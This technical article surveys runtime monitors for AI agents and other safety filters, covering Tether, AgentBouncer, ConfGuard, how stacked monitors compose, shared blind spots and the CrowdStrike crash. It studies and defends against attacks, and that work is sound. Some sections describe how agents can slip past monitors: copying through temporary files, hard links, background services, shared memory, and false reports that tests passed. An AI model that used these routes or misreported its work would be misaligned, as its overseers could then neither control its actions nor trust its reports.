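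*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool call and a script's action arrive at the boundary of a virtual machine as the same kind of event. A monitor there doesn't rely on the agent's software, but it can't follow data inside the machine. If the agent reads a file, compresses it and uploads the result, the monitor receives a read event and an upload event and has to work out whether they are connected.

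Lower-level events are sometimes easier to interpret. Some browser agents act only through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking at a certain screen position would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the web requests these actions produce, because the requests show what the agent is trying to change.

### Connecting an effect to its purpose

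An engineer could monitor at two levels and combine the records. AgentSight intercepts the agent's messages to its language model and also records system calls. It matches the two records by checking which process started which, whether an action followed a model's response within a fraction of a second, and whether the same file names or addresses appear in both. On three programming tasks, it slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. Its records can explain an attack, but AgentSight doesn't block operations.

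The connections can also be wrong. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that several agents may run commands at once, and two may even share a process, so matching by time can attribute one agent's action to another. Their system links a command to a process only if exactly one process in its records fits, and it marks the link as an inference. In their tests, the system correctly made no link when several processes fitted, but it made a false link when the right process was missing from the records and only a wrong one remained.

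Such mistakes affect decisions as well as logs. Joos and Pradel tested AgentSentinel, an earlier monitor that uses a language model to judge system events. On runs without an attack, 29 of its 36 false alarms occurred because it judged an event against an outdated tool call.

### How Tether works out what a command does

Tether, which a team from Google DeepMind, Google and two US universities published in November 2026, inspects each command's effects before they become permanent. *Tether* describes the process:

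1. Tether runs the command in a disposable file layer. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a temporary copy.
2. It traces the system calls of the command and any processes the command starts. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests.
3. It translates the trace into a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, copy, delete and upload.
4. The policy engine checks each action and updates the security labels on the data.
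5. If the policy allows all the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it throws the temporary copy away.

A network request often can't wait until the command ends, because the command needs the reply to continue. Tether checks the command's actions so far and then forwards the request or drops it. A forwarded request can't be recalled, even if a later action in the same command violates the policy.

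The translation in step 3 involves some guesswork. System calls show that a process read one file and wrote another, but not whether the new data came from the first file. Tether treats it as if it did, so a script that reads a.txt and then writes a fixed sentence to b.txt counts as copying a.txt to b.txt. This causes some false alarms, but it keeps Tether from losing track of data that did move.

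Let *σ*(*r*) be the label of file *r*'s contents and *T* the label of the agent's context, meaning what the agent has read so far. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels, and on a single scale of secrecy it picks the stricter one. The main rules are:

- copying file *r* to *d* sets *σ*(*d*) to *σ*(*r*) ⊔ loc(*d*), where loc(*d*) is the label of the destination folder's location
- reading *r* into the agent's context sets *T* to *T* ⊔ *σ*(*r*)
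- writing to *r* from the agent's context sets *σ*(*r*) to *σ*(*r*) ⊔ *T*.

A program can copy a sensitive file without showing its contents to the model, so copying sets the new file's label but does not change *T*. If the command prints the file, the contents enter the model's context and *T* rises. Files that the agent writes after that inherit the stricter label, since they might contain what it read. If copying also raised *T*, a single backup of a sensitive file could restrict the agent for the rest of the task.

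### The same upload, allowed and then refused

In *Tether*'s main example, an agent may upload a status report to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent may also read a company's inventory for local checks, but the inventory must not leave the computer. The inventory starts out labeled Sensitive and the report Public. The policy allows the agent to upload only Public files.

| Step | Command | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
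| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The command text is identical in steps 1 and 3, so a monitor that judged each command separately would have to allow both or refuse both. Refusing both would block the agent's legitimate work. Tether also refuses the last upload if the inventory reaches the report through a temporary file, because each copy passes the label on. It allows the agent to copy a public template to a different file and upload that file.

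InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a policy language whose rules for tool calls can depend on the agent's earlier actions. According to *Tether*, a Dogwood rule can block step 3 if the agent made the copy with a tool that names the source and destination. But the rule covers only a limited period, at most 24 hours by default, and the agent can get around it by copying through a temporary file. A second rule can cover two copies in a row, and a third can cover three.

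The number of patterns grows quickly. If *m* actions can copy data, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. For three such actions and chains of up to four copies, that is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns. A broader Dogwood rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block the harmless template. AWS has since paired Dogwood with a sandbox that records which files a command reads and writes. This narrows the gap, but the sandbox keeps these records only for commands built into its own shell.

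### What Tether's trials include

The team replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. In the adversarial runs, an agent had a harmful side task besides its ordinary one. Every run used the same policy of 24 rules in four parts, and a refusal under any part was final. Only the labels and the lists of permitted files and sites varied with the task.

| Benchmark | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs wrongly blocked |
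| --- | --- | --- |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, such as changes made while installing a package. Another 7 involved sites the task hadn't listed. The other 17 came from reading sensitive files, often by accident. For example, a search through every folder opens secret files along with the rest, and the trace doesn't show whether the agent used them.

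Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and was of a kind Tether could trace and interpret. Kucukkurt and Elasky (2026), in *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, released 550 adversarial and 550 benign runs in the first benchmark. Of these, Tether's trial leaves out 351 adversarial and 332 benign runs, or 62% of the total.

The team left out some runs because it couldn't replay them, for example when it couldn't imitate an outside service that the agent had used. It left out others because they involved background processes or databases, which Tether doesn't model in detail. It also left out runs where the harm was in the content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit.

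*Tether* reports that 28.2% of runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second require someone or something to understand the content. A stricter policy could intercept a further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, by forbidding all background processes and database connections. But that policy would also stop an agent whose job was to repair a database, and *Tether* doesn't report how much benign work it would block.

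The trials show that Tether's labels and rules work well on the actions it models, but not what share of all attacks it would stop. Even for those actions, the false-alarm rate may be higher on unfamiliar tasks, because the team refined Tether's policy using benchmark runs. Replaying a recording also can't show whether an agent would recover after a mistaken refusal.

The team ran Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, on the same in-scope runs. With default settings, it caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of benign runs. With Tether's policy in its instructions, it caught 89.2% and wrongly blocked 3.5%, below Tether's overall 4.7%. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts. These runs favour Tether because they exclude attacks that depend on content, where a language model might do better.

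The tracing also needed repairs. The team asked another model to get around Tether in a small test environment, counting only actions within Tether's scope. Early versions had gaps. For example, they didn't handle hard links, which give one file a second name. Over three versions, the success rate of these attacks fell from 40% to zero. The proofs were about the policy, so they couldn't have revealed these gaps in the tracing.

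### AgentBouncer and the cases its rules leave open

AgentBouncer checks system calls while the command is running. Linux passes each file, network, program-launch or process-control operation to AgentBouncer before carrying it out. A refused operation fails as if the program lacked permission, and the rest of the program can continue. In the validate_patch example, AgentBouncer refused only the deletion. The tool still checked the patch, and the agent completed its task.

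AgentBouncer has a fixed list of 60 permissions for common operations, such as loading system libraries, and can reuse decisions from earlier in the same run. If neither applies, a language model decides whether the operation is safe and whether the task needs it, based on the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's explanation and the requested operation. AgentBouncer is therefore only partly a monitor with fixed rules. In runs without an attack, it made an average of 28,167 decisions per run, 7.8 of them by the language model.

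Joos and Pradel combined real programming tasks with 340 attacks. Some put instructions in the task description, and others hid the harmful action in a tool, a script or the code the agent was working on. The table compares AgentBouncer with some of the alternatives they tested:

| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
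| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, with a trained classifier | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer without its language model | The same, with only the fixed list | 0% | 8.24% |

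Drift stopped most attacks in the task description but none of those hidden in tools, scripts or code. LlamaGuard-Tool stopped most attacks of every kind, but only by refusing around 70% of harmless tool calls. AgentSentinel kills the process after a harmful event, and in 24 attacks the full damage was already done by then. It also can't read the web address or contents of a request, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks. It doesn't monitor the killing of unrelated processes, so 16 of 20 attacks of that kind succeeded.

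Much of the failure in the last row came from this particular list, which didn't allow the agent to change the code it was supposed to repair, so the row is weaker evidence against fixed rules than it looks. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. Tether's rules block far less benign work in its own trials, partly because someone set the labels and permissions for each task. The two systems' scores come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

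The language model restores most of the agent's usefulness but lets some attacks succeed. Most of the 36 successful attacks involved steps that weren't clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The model also doesn't receive the text that a program is about to write, so 5 of 20 attempts succeeded in putting malicious code in a file that runs whenever a terminal opens. Attacks that added text to the user's task succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the others. The language model reads that added text too, so an attacker can use the text to make a doubtful step look necessary.

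### Bypass paths for software agents

With BypassIO, each filter can veto the bypass before reads skip it. The paths that let an agent bypass its monitor usually have no such veto step, and moving the monitor to a lower level closes only some of them.

A tool-call monitor misses undeclared side effects, like the deletion in validate_patch. A system-call monitor can catch them if the tool runs on the same computer. But many tools run on another company's servers, and a monitor on the user's computer then receives only the request and the reply, not the operations in between.

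Background services are harder to cover. An agent can ask a program that is already running, such as a task scheduler, to do something later. The scheduler performs the operation, so a monitor that follows only the agent's own processes misses it. Tether stops tracing when the foreground command ends. It can pause any processes that remain, or its policy can forbid them. Joos and Pradel mention a longer delay, where the agent writes code that causes harm only when an automated build runs it after the agent has finished.

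A monitor that relies on labels can lose track of data once the agent stores it somewhere the monitor doesn't trace. Suppose an agent stores part of the inventory in a database and retrieves it the next day. *Tether*'s file labels don't show which row the data came from. One label for the whole database would keep the data protected, but would also restrict every harmless row. An outside website is worse, because it can pass the data on to anyone without another request from the agent. Data can also move within one computer without the ordinary read and write calls, for example through memory that two programs share. This is similar to a mapped file on a direct-access volume in Windows. *Tether* blocks such interfaces altogether.

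An agent can get around all three kinds of monitor through text that a person reads. It might report that its tests passed when it never ran them, or advise the user to turn off a security setting. If the user follows the advice, the change comes from the user's own account and permissions. Hempel and colleagues exclude harm caused by the agent's response text alone from their monitor's scope. Attaching a monitor at a lower level wouldn't help, because the user asked for the text and every monitor has to let it through.

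## Does adding monitors add safety, and does their order matter?

Adding a monitor that can only refuse actions never makes a stack more permissive, and the order of such monitors usually doesn't matter. Monitors that change actions can undo each other's corrections, so their order can determine whether the result is safe. Another monitor also adds more safety if it catches harmful actions that the others miss.

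### Why Microsoft assigns altitudes

Windows 10 installs at least nine minifilters by default, according to OSR, so a new one needs a position among them. Its developer emails Microsoft to request an altitude and describes what the filter does. Microsoft's *Request a filter altitude identifier* states that Microsoft may assign a different altitude from the one requested, depending partly on the filter's function.

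Antivirus filters belong above encryption filters. The table shows what the antivirus filter receives in each order, leaving the cache aside:

| Event | Antivirus above encryption | Antivirus below encryption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program writes a file | Plain data, before encryption | Encrypted data |
| A program reads a file | Plain data, after decryption | Encrypted data |
| The file contains a known virus | The scan can find it | The scan finds nothing |

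If the filters are in the wrong order, the encryption filter still works. The antivirus filter still receives every read and write, but it searches encrypted data for patterns that occur only in unencrypted data. Neither filter reports an error. This happened to the antivirus minifilter in Jeng's support case even though its altitude was correct.

The wrong order can also make files unreadable. Microsoft's sample application describes an imaginary filter, DataKleen, that removes every byte with a value between 128 and 255 when a program reads a file. Its requested altitude, 268400, is above the encryption filters. If it were below them, it would remove about half of the encrypted bytes, because encrypted data looks random and half of all possible byte values are in that range. The encryption filter could not recover the file from the remaining bytes.

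For some pairs of filters, either order could be reasonable. Replication filters copy data to remote servers, and Microsoft assigns them higher altitudes than encryption filters. They therefore receive unencrypted data, and the remote copy is readable unless something else encrypts it. A replication filter below the encryption filter would send encrypted data, which would be safer if someone broke into the server but useless to anyone without the key.

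### Monitors that only refuse

OSR distinguishes standard minifilters, which observe operations and may approve or refuse them, from isolation minifilters, which show programs different data from what is on the disk. An encryption filter is an isolation minifilter, and it rewrites data. Most antivirus scanners are standard minifilters. Standard minifilters that only approve or refuse operations are veto monitors, and two such scanners would give the same final answer in either order.

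This is easy to prove for veto monitors that keep no record of earlier actions. Let *A*ᵢ be the set of actions that monitor *i* allows. A stack of *n* monitors allows an action only if every monitor does, so it allows the set

*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ.

Veto monitors together permit only the actions that every one of them allows. The order of the monitors doesn't change this set, and adding another monitor can't make it larger. An engineer can therefore add a veto monitor without studying the others, at least as far as permissions for a single action are concerned.

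Order can matter again if the monitors keep records. Suppose one monitor allows an agent three emails a day and another refuses emails to anyone outside the company. The agent tries to send three emails to outsiders and then one to a colleague. If the quota monitor comes first and counts every email it allows, the three emails to outsiders use up the quota even though the other monitor refuses them, and the email to the colleague can't go out. If the quota monitor comes second, it never receives the emails to outsiders, so the colleague gets the message.

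*Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005) offers a way to avoid this problem. Polymer is a language for writing security policies for Java programs. Each policy has a query function that returns a suggestion for handling an action but must not change anything. Separate functions update the policy's records, and they run only if the system follows the suggestion. With this design, the quota monitor would count an email only after the combined decision allowed it.

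A system can also combine more than two kinds of response without depending on the order of its monitors. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) ranks four responses from least to most strict: allow, flag, quarantine and deny. When several policies evaluate the same event in parallel, the system applies the strictest response.

### The four properties of Tether's policies

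Tether's policies do keep records, in the form of labels on files and on the agent's context. A policy in *Tether* can have its own rules, a default decision, and references to other policies that it either requires or grants. Tether combines them as follows:

1. If any of the policy's own rules denies the action, the answer is deny.
2. If at least one of those rules allows it and none denies it, the answer so far is allow.
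3. If no rule applies, the default decides. A granted policy that allows the action can turn a default of deny into allow.
4. Every required policy must also allow the action. If one doesn't, the answer is deny.

The team proved four properties of this scheme in Lean:

| Property | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deny-overrides monotonicity | Adding rules can't reverse a denial by an existing rule | A rule denies uploads of the inventory. A new rule that allows uploads to GitHub doesn't change that |
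| Non-bypassability of required policies | If a required policy denies an action, nothing else in the policy can allow it | A department requires the company's policy and adds looser rules of its own. The company's denials still hold |
| Order independence | Listing the rules, required policies or granted policies in another order changes no decision | Two developers can add rules without agreeing on whose come first |
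| Unchanged state after a denial | A denied action leaves the labels and the agent's privilege level as they were | A denied attempt to read a secret file doesn't restrict what the agent can do next |

Deny-overrides monotonicity protects only denials that come from a rule. Suppose a policy denies by default and has no rule about uploads, so it denies them all. Adding a rule that allows uploads of public files makes the policy more permissive. An engineer who wants a guarantee that an addition will never allow anything that was previously denied should add it as a required policy. The policy in Tether's trials works this way, with four required policies and a default of allow.

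Order independence applies only to the order in which a policy lists its parts. The order of the agent's actions still matters, as it did when the agent copied the inventory over a harmless report and then tried to upload the report.

These proofs establish how rules combine, but they would also hold for a badly chosen set of rules. The team therefore proved seven further properties of the policy it used in the trials. One is that data labeled Secret never enters the agent's context, provided the context contains none at the start. The team used a language model to write these proofs and Lean to check them.

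### Two corrections that undo each other

Rewriting monitors don't combine as neatly. For example, a robot with two driven wheels might take a command (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the speed of the left wheel and *y* is the speed of the right wheel. An object is directly in front of the right wheel, so filter A requires *y* ≤ 0. A person is to the robot's right, and the robot turns right when its left wheel is faster, so filter B requires *y* ≥ *x*.

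The learned controller requests (2, 1), which breaks both rules. Each filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one that satisfies its own rule. Filter A does this by lowering *y* to 0, and filter B by setting both wheels to the average of the two speeds.

| Method | After the first correction | Final command | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | Breaks A: the robot drives over the object |
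| B, then A | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0) | Breaks B: the robot turns towards the person |
| Both rules at once | None | (0, 0) | Satisfies both: the robot stops |

Both filters are correct on their own, but no choice of altitudes would make the pair safe. Running them repeatedly helps but isn't enough. After *n* rounds of A followed by B, the command is (2¹⁻ⁿ, 2¹⁻ⁿ), so each round halves the right wheel's forward speed but never brings it to zero.

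A veto monitor at the bottom of the stack could check the final command against both rules. It would catch the error whichever order the monitors above it ran in, but the robot would need a fallback, such as stopping, for when a command is vetoed.

The more direct solution is to give all the rules to a single safety filter. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) does this with one optimisation that finds the closest command satisfying every constraint. This is less convenient than writing the filters separately, because every rule must be in a form that the same solver can use.

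### When no command is safe

A joint filter also fails if the rules contradict each other. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a 35-metre gap had to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more. Suppose a second rule protects the car from a truck close behind and limits braking to 3. With *u* for acceleration, the rules are:

- −4 − *u* ≥ 0, for the obstacle in front
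- 3 + *u* ≥ 0, for the truck behind.

Adding the two inequalities cancels *u* and leaves −1 ≥ 0, which is false, so no command satisfies both. Cohen and colleagues give the general version of this test for constraints that depend linearly on the command. Such constraints are compatible exactly when every sum with nonnegative weights that cancels the command leaves a nonnegative number.

A joint filter would report that the problem has no solution, but two separate filters would hide the conflict. The car brakes at 3 if the filter for the truck comes last, and at 4 if the filter for the obstacle does. Because the lowest filter determines how hard the car brakes, an engineer who ordered the filters without considering the conflict would have settled it by accident.

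Cohen and colleagues prove that conflicts can't occur among rules that set a lower and an upper limit on each of several quantities, such as a drone's position in each direction, if the machine can control those quantities separately. But the proof doesn't account for limits on the motors or brakes. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that with such limits, a joint filter may have a solution in only some states. The engineer then has to either keep the machine within those states, which means intervening earlier, or decide in advance which rule gives way.

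### A test for interference

The same problem occurs in software. *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, describes a monitor that controls access to files and closes any that a program leaves open. If a logging monitor runs alongside it, the log records what the program did but not which files the other monitor closed.

They propose a test that a computer can apply before the program runs. For each monitor, let *R* be the set of actions it intercepts and *E* the set of actions it may suppress or carry out itself. Two monitors can run side by side without interfering if

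*R*₁ ∩ *E*₂ = ∅ and *R*₂ ∩ *E*₁ = ∅.

In other words, neither monitor may suppress or carry out actions the other intercepts. A limit on memory use passes this test with the file monitor because the two deal with different actions. The logging monitor fails because closing a file is in its *R* and in the file monitor's *E*. The robot's filters would also fail, since each changes the commands the other checks.

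A programmer can still combine monitors that fail the test by putting them in an explicit sequence. If the logging monitor comes after the file monitor, it records the extra closures but misses anything the file monitor suppressed. Positioning a logging minifilter involves the same trade-off.

Polymer, the later system, uses a more cautious rule for conflicting changes. If two policies would replace the result of an action with different values, their combination refuses the action. The order of the policies therefore doesn't affect the outcome, but refusing an action is less useful in a moving robot than in an email program.

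Order still matters in Polymer when policies insert actions. The first policy's insertions run first, and Bauer and colleagues note that these insertions may change the second policy's suggestion. Polymer also checks inserted actions, which preserves complete mediation but can create endless loops. A policy that responds to an action by inserting the same action would trigger itself, much as an antivirus filter could once block its own reads.

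*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that enforcement doesn't compose in general, either in series or in parallel. Two monitors that each enforce their own rule correctly may still fail to enforce both rules when combined.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Veto monitors may all miss the same harmful actions, even if they combine perfectly. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, 0.1% of harmful actions get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

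Now suppose 5% of harmful actions get past every monitor, perhaps because nobody thought to write a rule about them. Each monitor also misses some of the others, bringing its total to 10%. If *m* is each monitor's miss rate, *s* is the shared part and the remaining misses are independent, then *n* monitors together miss

*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*m* − *s*)/(1 − *s*))ⁿ.

With *m* = 0.1, *s* = 0.05 and *n* = 3, this is 5.01%. Out of 10,000 harmful actions, about 501 get through instead of 10. A fourth monitor with the same blind spot would stop only one or two more.

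Testing each monitor separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each one misses 10% in both cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested monitors for agents together on 560 actions that they should have blocked. One monitor was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models that judged each proposed action. The table counts a request for human review as a catch:

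| Pair | Missed separately | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two language models come close to the invented example, with about half of each one's misses shared by the other. Yang calculates the equivalent number of independent monitors as ln *P*/ln *g*, where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two language models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent monitors, the mixed pair to about 2.1, and the three monitors in the invented example to 1.3.

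Yang's results favour combining different kinds of monitor, but they don't prove that the text patterns and language models fail independently. Only seven actions got past both monitors in the mixed pair, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The test also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the monitors. Someone who knew the patterns could write an action that avoids them, then work on getting the language model to approve it.

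Independence also isn't enough if a monitor is weak. The text patterns missed 52.9% of a set of actions involving cloud services and similar systems, and a monitor that weak only roughly halves what its partner lets through. When Yang used extra patterns for cloud services, the text patterns' overall miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the extra patterns caught nothing that had got past any three of the language models together.

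### How fixed monitors come to share blind spots

Fixed rules can fail together even if they were written separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

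Monitors can also fail together because they share an input or a route. Three minifilters on a volume all miss a read that uses BypassIO, however different their rules are. Similarly, safety filters that share a distance sensor all brake too late if the sensor overstates the gap. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that a monitor built on a large learned model can overlap with the system it watches and fail along with it.

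*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, notes that equipment can detect a cooling failure through flow, pressure or temperature. Measuring different quantities makes the sensors less likely to fail together, but all three could still depend on the same power supply.

### ConfGuard and a monitor of data sources

*ConfGuard* states that a provenance monitor and its own physical checks for maintenance agents "reject disjoint sets of calls", which would mean that no call fails both.

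ConfGuard itself consists of two checks. A sensor check compares the predicted remaining life of a machine with the machine's recent history, because a worn part doesn't repair itself. A decision check applies a fixed rule to the same prediction and rejects the agent's call if its urgency differs from the rule's answer. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded in simulated tests with one language model:

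| Defence | Injected text changes the urgency | Injected text changes other details, such as a part number | Altered sensor data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to the model only | 29% | 18% | 54% |
| Provenance monitor | 29% | 0% | 54% |
| Sensor check only | 26% | 16% | 8% |
| Decision check only | 0% | 18% | 88% |
| Both ConfGuard checks | 0% | 16% | 12% |
| Both checks and the provenance monitor | 0% | 0% | 12% |

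These results are good evidence that the monitors complement each other. The provenance monitor stopped the attacks on part numbers, which ConfGuard mostly missed, and ConfGuard stopped most of the attacks that the provenance monitor missed.

*ConfGuard* reports success rates for each kind of attack and doesn't compare individual calls, so its results don't show that the monitors reject entirely different calls. A call with both a false urgency and an injected part number should fail both checks. In the attacks on part numbers and similar details, ConfGuard sent 8% of cases to a person and the provenance monitor stopped 18%, but the combination stopped only 24%, so the two must have overlapped on about 2% of cases.

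Complete separation would also have a drawback, because two monitors that never reject the same call cannot back each other up. Together they cover more kinds of attack, but if one breaks, every attack it would have caught gets through.

The last column also shows that adding a monitor can reduce safety. With altered sensor data, the fixed rule called for urgent maintenance on healthy machines. Without the decision check, the language model ordered a harmless inspection in 102 of 300 such cases. The decision check rejected those inspections because they differed from the rule's answer, then gave the model that answer and let it try once more. The attack's success rate rose from 54% to 88%.

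The decision check supplied the answer, whereas a pure veto would only have rejected the inspections. It therefore behaved more like a rewriting monitor, and it passed on an error from the sensor data. Putting the sensor check before it lowered the rate to 12%, but the rate was 8% with the sensor check alone.

### The costs of stacking

False refusals accumulate as an engineer adds veto monitors, because any one monitor can stop an action. If three monitors each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless actions and their errors are independent, the stack refuses 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of them. If all three make the same mistakes, the stack refuses only 5%. Shared errors therefore reduce false refusals, though they also make the stack miss more attacks.

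Most refusals may be false even when each monitor is accurate, because attacks are rare. Suppose one agent run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches every attack but blocks 4.7% of harmless runs, which was Tether's overall rate in its trials. The monitor would block about 47 harmless runs for each attack it stops.

The cost of a false refusal depends on whether the agent gets a second try. In ConfGuard's tests without an attack, the two checks sent 46% of decisions to a person when the agent had no second try and 8% when it had one. *ConfGuard* assumes that each human review costs $45, so the second try reduced the cost of review from $20.70 to $3.60 per decision. That reduction makes the system affordable, although the second try also made the sensor attacks worse.

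The delay a monitor adds depends on its type. ConfGuard's two checks and the provenance check took about 105 microseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, while the language model took a median of 22.8 seconds. A large learned model used as a monitor can be too slow for a robot. *Modular Safety Guardrails* suggests letting a quick check make cautious adjustments while a slower one finishes.

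Veto monitors can run at the same time if they don't depend on each other's records, so their total delay is that of the slowest one. Stacked monitors that rewrite their input have to run in turn because each needs the previous one's output, so their delays add up.

Some of the work is also redundant. Polymer normally combines two policies by querying both, even if only one deals with the action. Bauer and colleagues therefore provide an alternative that skips the second policy when the first deals with the action. It gives the same decisions as querying both if the policies never deal with the same action, but otherwise the first policy can overrule the second.

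Running the check that needs the least compute first, and stopping at the first refusal, saves compute only when an early check refuses an action. Most actions are harmless and pass the first check, so the checks that need more compute still have to run.

Sharing work between monitors saves time but makes them less independent. Tether traces each command once and applies all four required policies to the result, which is faster than having four separate monitors each trace the command. But when an early version of Tether's tracing failed to handle hard links, all four policies relied on the same incomplete trace.

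## What happens when a monitor is wrong about the layer below it?

A monitor that is wrong about the layer below it can follow its rule exactly and still fail to prevent harm. Checking the rule doesn't reveal the problem, because the mistake is in something the rule takes for granted. A monitor can be wrong about its own input in the same way. The table gives an example for each kind of false assumption:

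| Subject of the assumption | False assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The format of data | A list has 21 values, but it has 20 | The monitor reads invalid memory and crashes |
| The effect of a command | The brakes deliver what the monitor commands, but they deliver half | The car hits the obstacle |
| Measurements | The sensors are honest, but an attacker controls some of them | The fallback takes over too late or never |
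| The outcome of a permitted action | An error means that an email didn't go out, but it did | A second attempt sends it twice |

### The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

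The update was for Falcon, a security product with a Windows kernel driver called csagent.sys. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), CrowdStrike had registered csagent.sys as a file system filter driver, in the activity monitor group. The software that crashed was therefore a monitor in the driver stack.

Falcon has to detect new kinds of attack quickly, and releasing a new driver for each one would be slow. The driver therefore contains an interpreter, and CrowdStrike sends it detection rules as data. Each rule has a pattern for every field of an event on the computer, and the interpreter compares each pattern with the field's value. A wildcard is a pattern that matches any value.

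CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash back five months:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon with a new type of rule for attacks that abuse named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 fields, but the driver's code supplied only 20 values. No step in building the software compared the two numbers.
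2. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases, and the rules in all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field. The interpreter never needed the missing value, so the tests passed. A separate stress test passed too.
3. The first rules of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.
4. On 19 July, CrowdStrike prepared two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked them against the definition, which promised 21 inputs, and passed them.
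5. CrowdStrike sent the rules to customers. The next time Windows notified the driver of a relevant event, the interpreter looked for the 21st value in a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

According to Microsoft's analysis of the crash reports, the driver checked the memory address before reading from it, but only to make sure that it wasn't zero. The address was meaningless but not zero, so it passed the check.

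One part of CrowdStrike's software specified 21 input values, but another part supplied only 20. The monitor's false assumption was about its own input, not about the disk or file system below it.

The validator could not have caught the mistake, because it relied on the same wrong definition as the rules. CrowdStrike also puts each version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification tests, but these use the rules that exist at the time, and the rule that caused the crash came later.

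The damage was worse because the driver ran in the kernel. When an ordinary program reads invalid memory, Windows closes the program and keeps running. Windows can't recover that way when kernel code fails, so one bad read stopped the whole computer, just as running out of kernel stack did with the older filters.

### A car that brakes half as hard as it should

In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second could brake at 8 metres per second squared, so its safety filter had to command full braking at least 25 metres before an obstacle. Suppose the manufacturer adds a comfort limiter between the filter and the brakes that caps braking at 4 metres per second squared, but does not update the filter.

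At 25 metres, the filter commands 8 and the limiter passes on 4. The car's speed *w* when it reaches the obstacle is given by:

*w*² = 20² − 2 × 4 × 25 = 200

The car, which needed 50 metres to stop, hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The filter and the limiter both worked as designed, so testing either one alone would not reveal a fault.

In general, if the filter assumes a braking rate *b* and waits until the last moment, but the car brakes at a lower rate *a*, then

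*w* = *v*√(1 − *a*/*b*).

The square root makes small errors surprisingly costly:

| Actual braking (m/s²) | Shortfall | Speed at the obstacle (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | None | 0 |
| 7.6 | 5% | 4.5 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 7.1 |
| 6 | 25% | 10 |
| 4 | 50% | 14.1 |

A filter that intervenes earlier does better but can still fail. The control barrier filter with *γ* = 1 starts slowing the same car at 45 metres. It brakes gently at first because it assumes that harder braking will be available later. With the limiter in place, the car still hits the obstacle at just under 10 metres per second.

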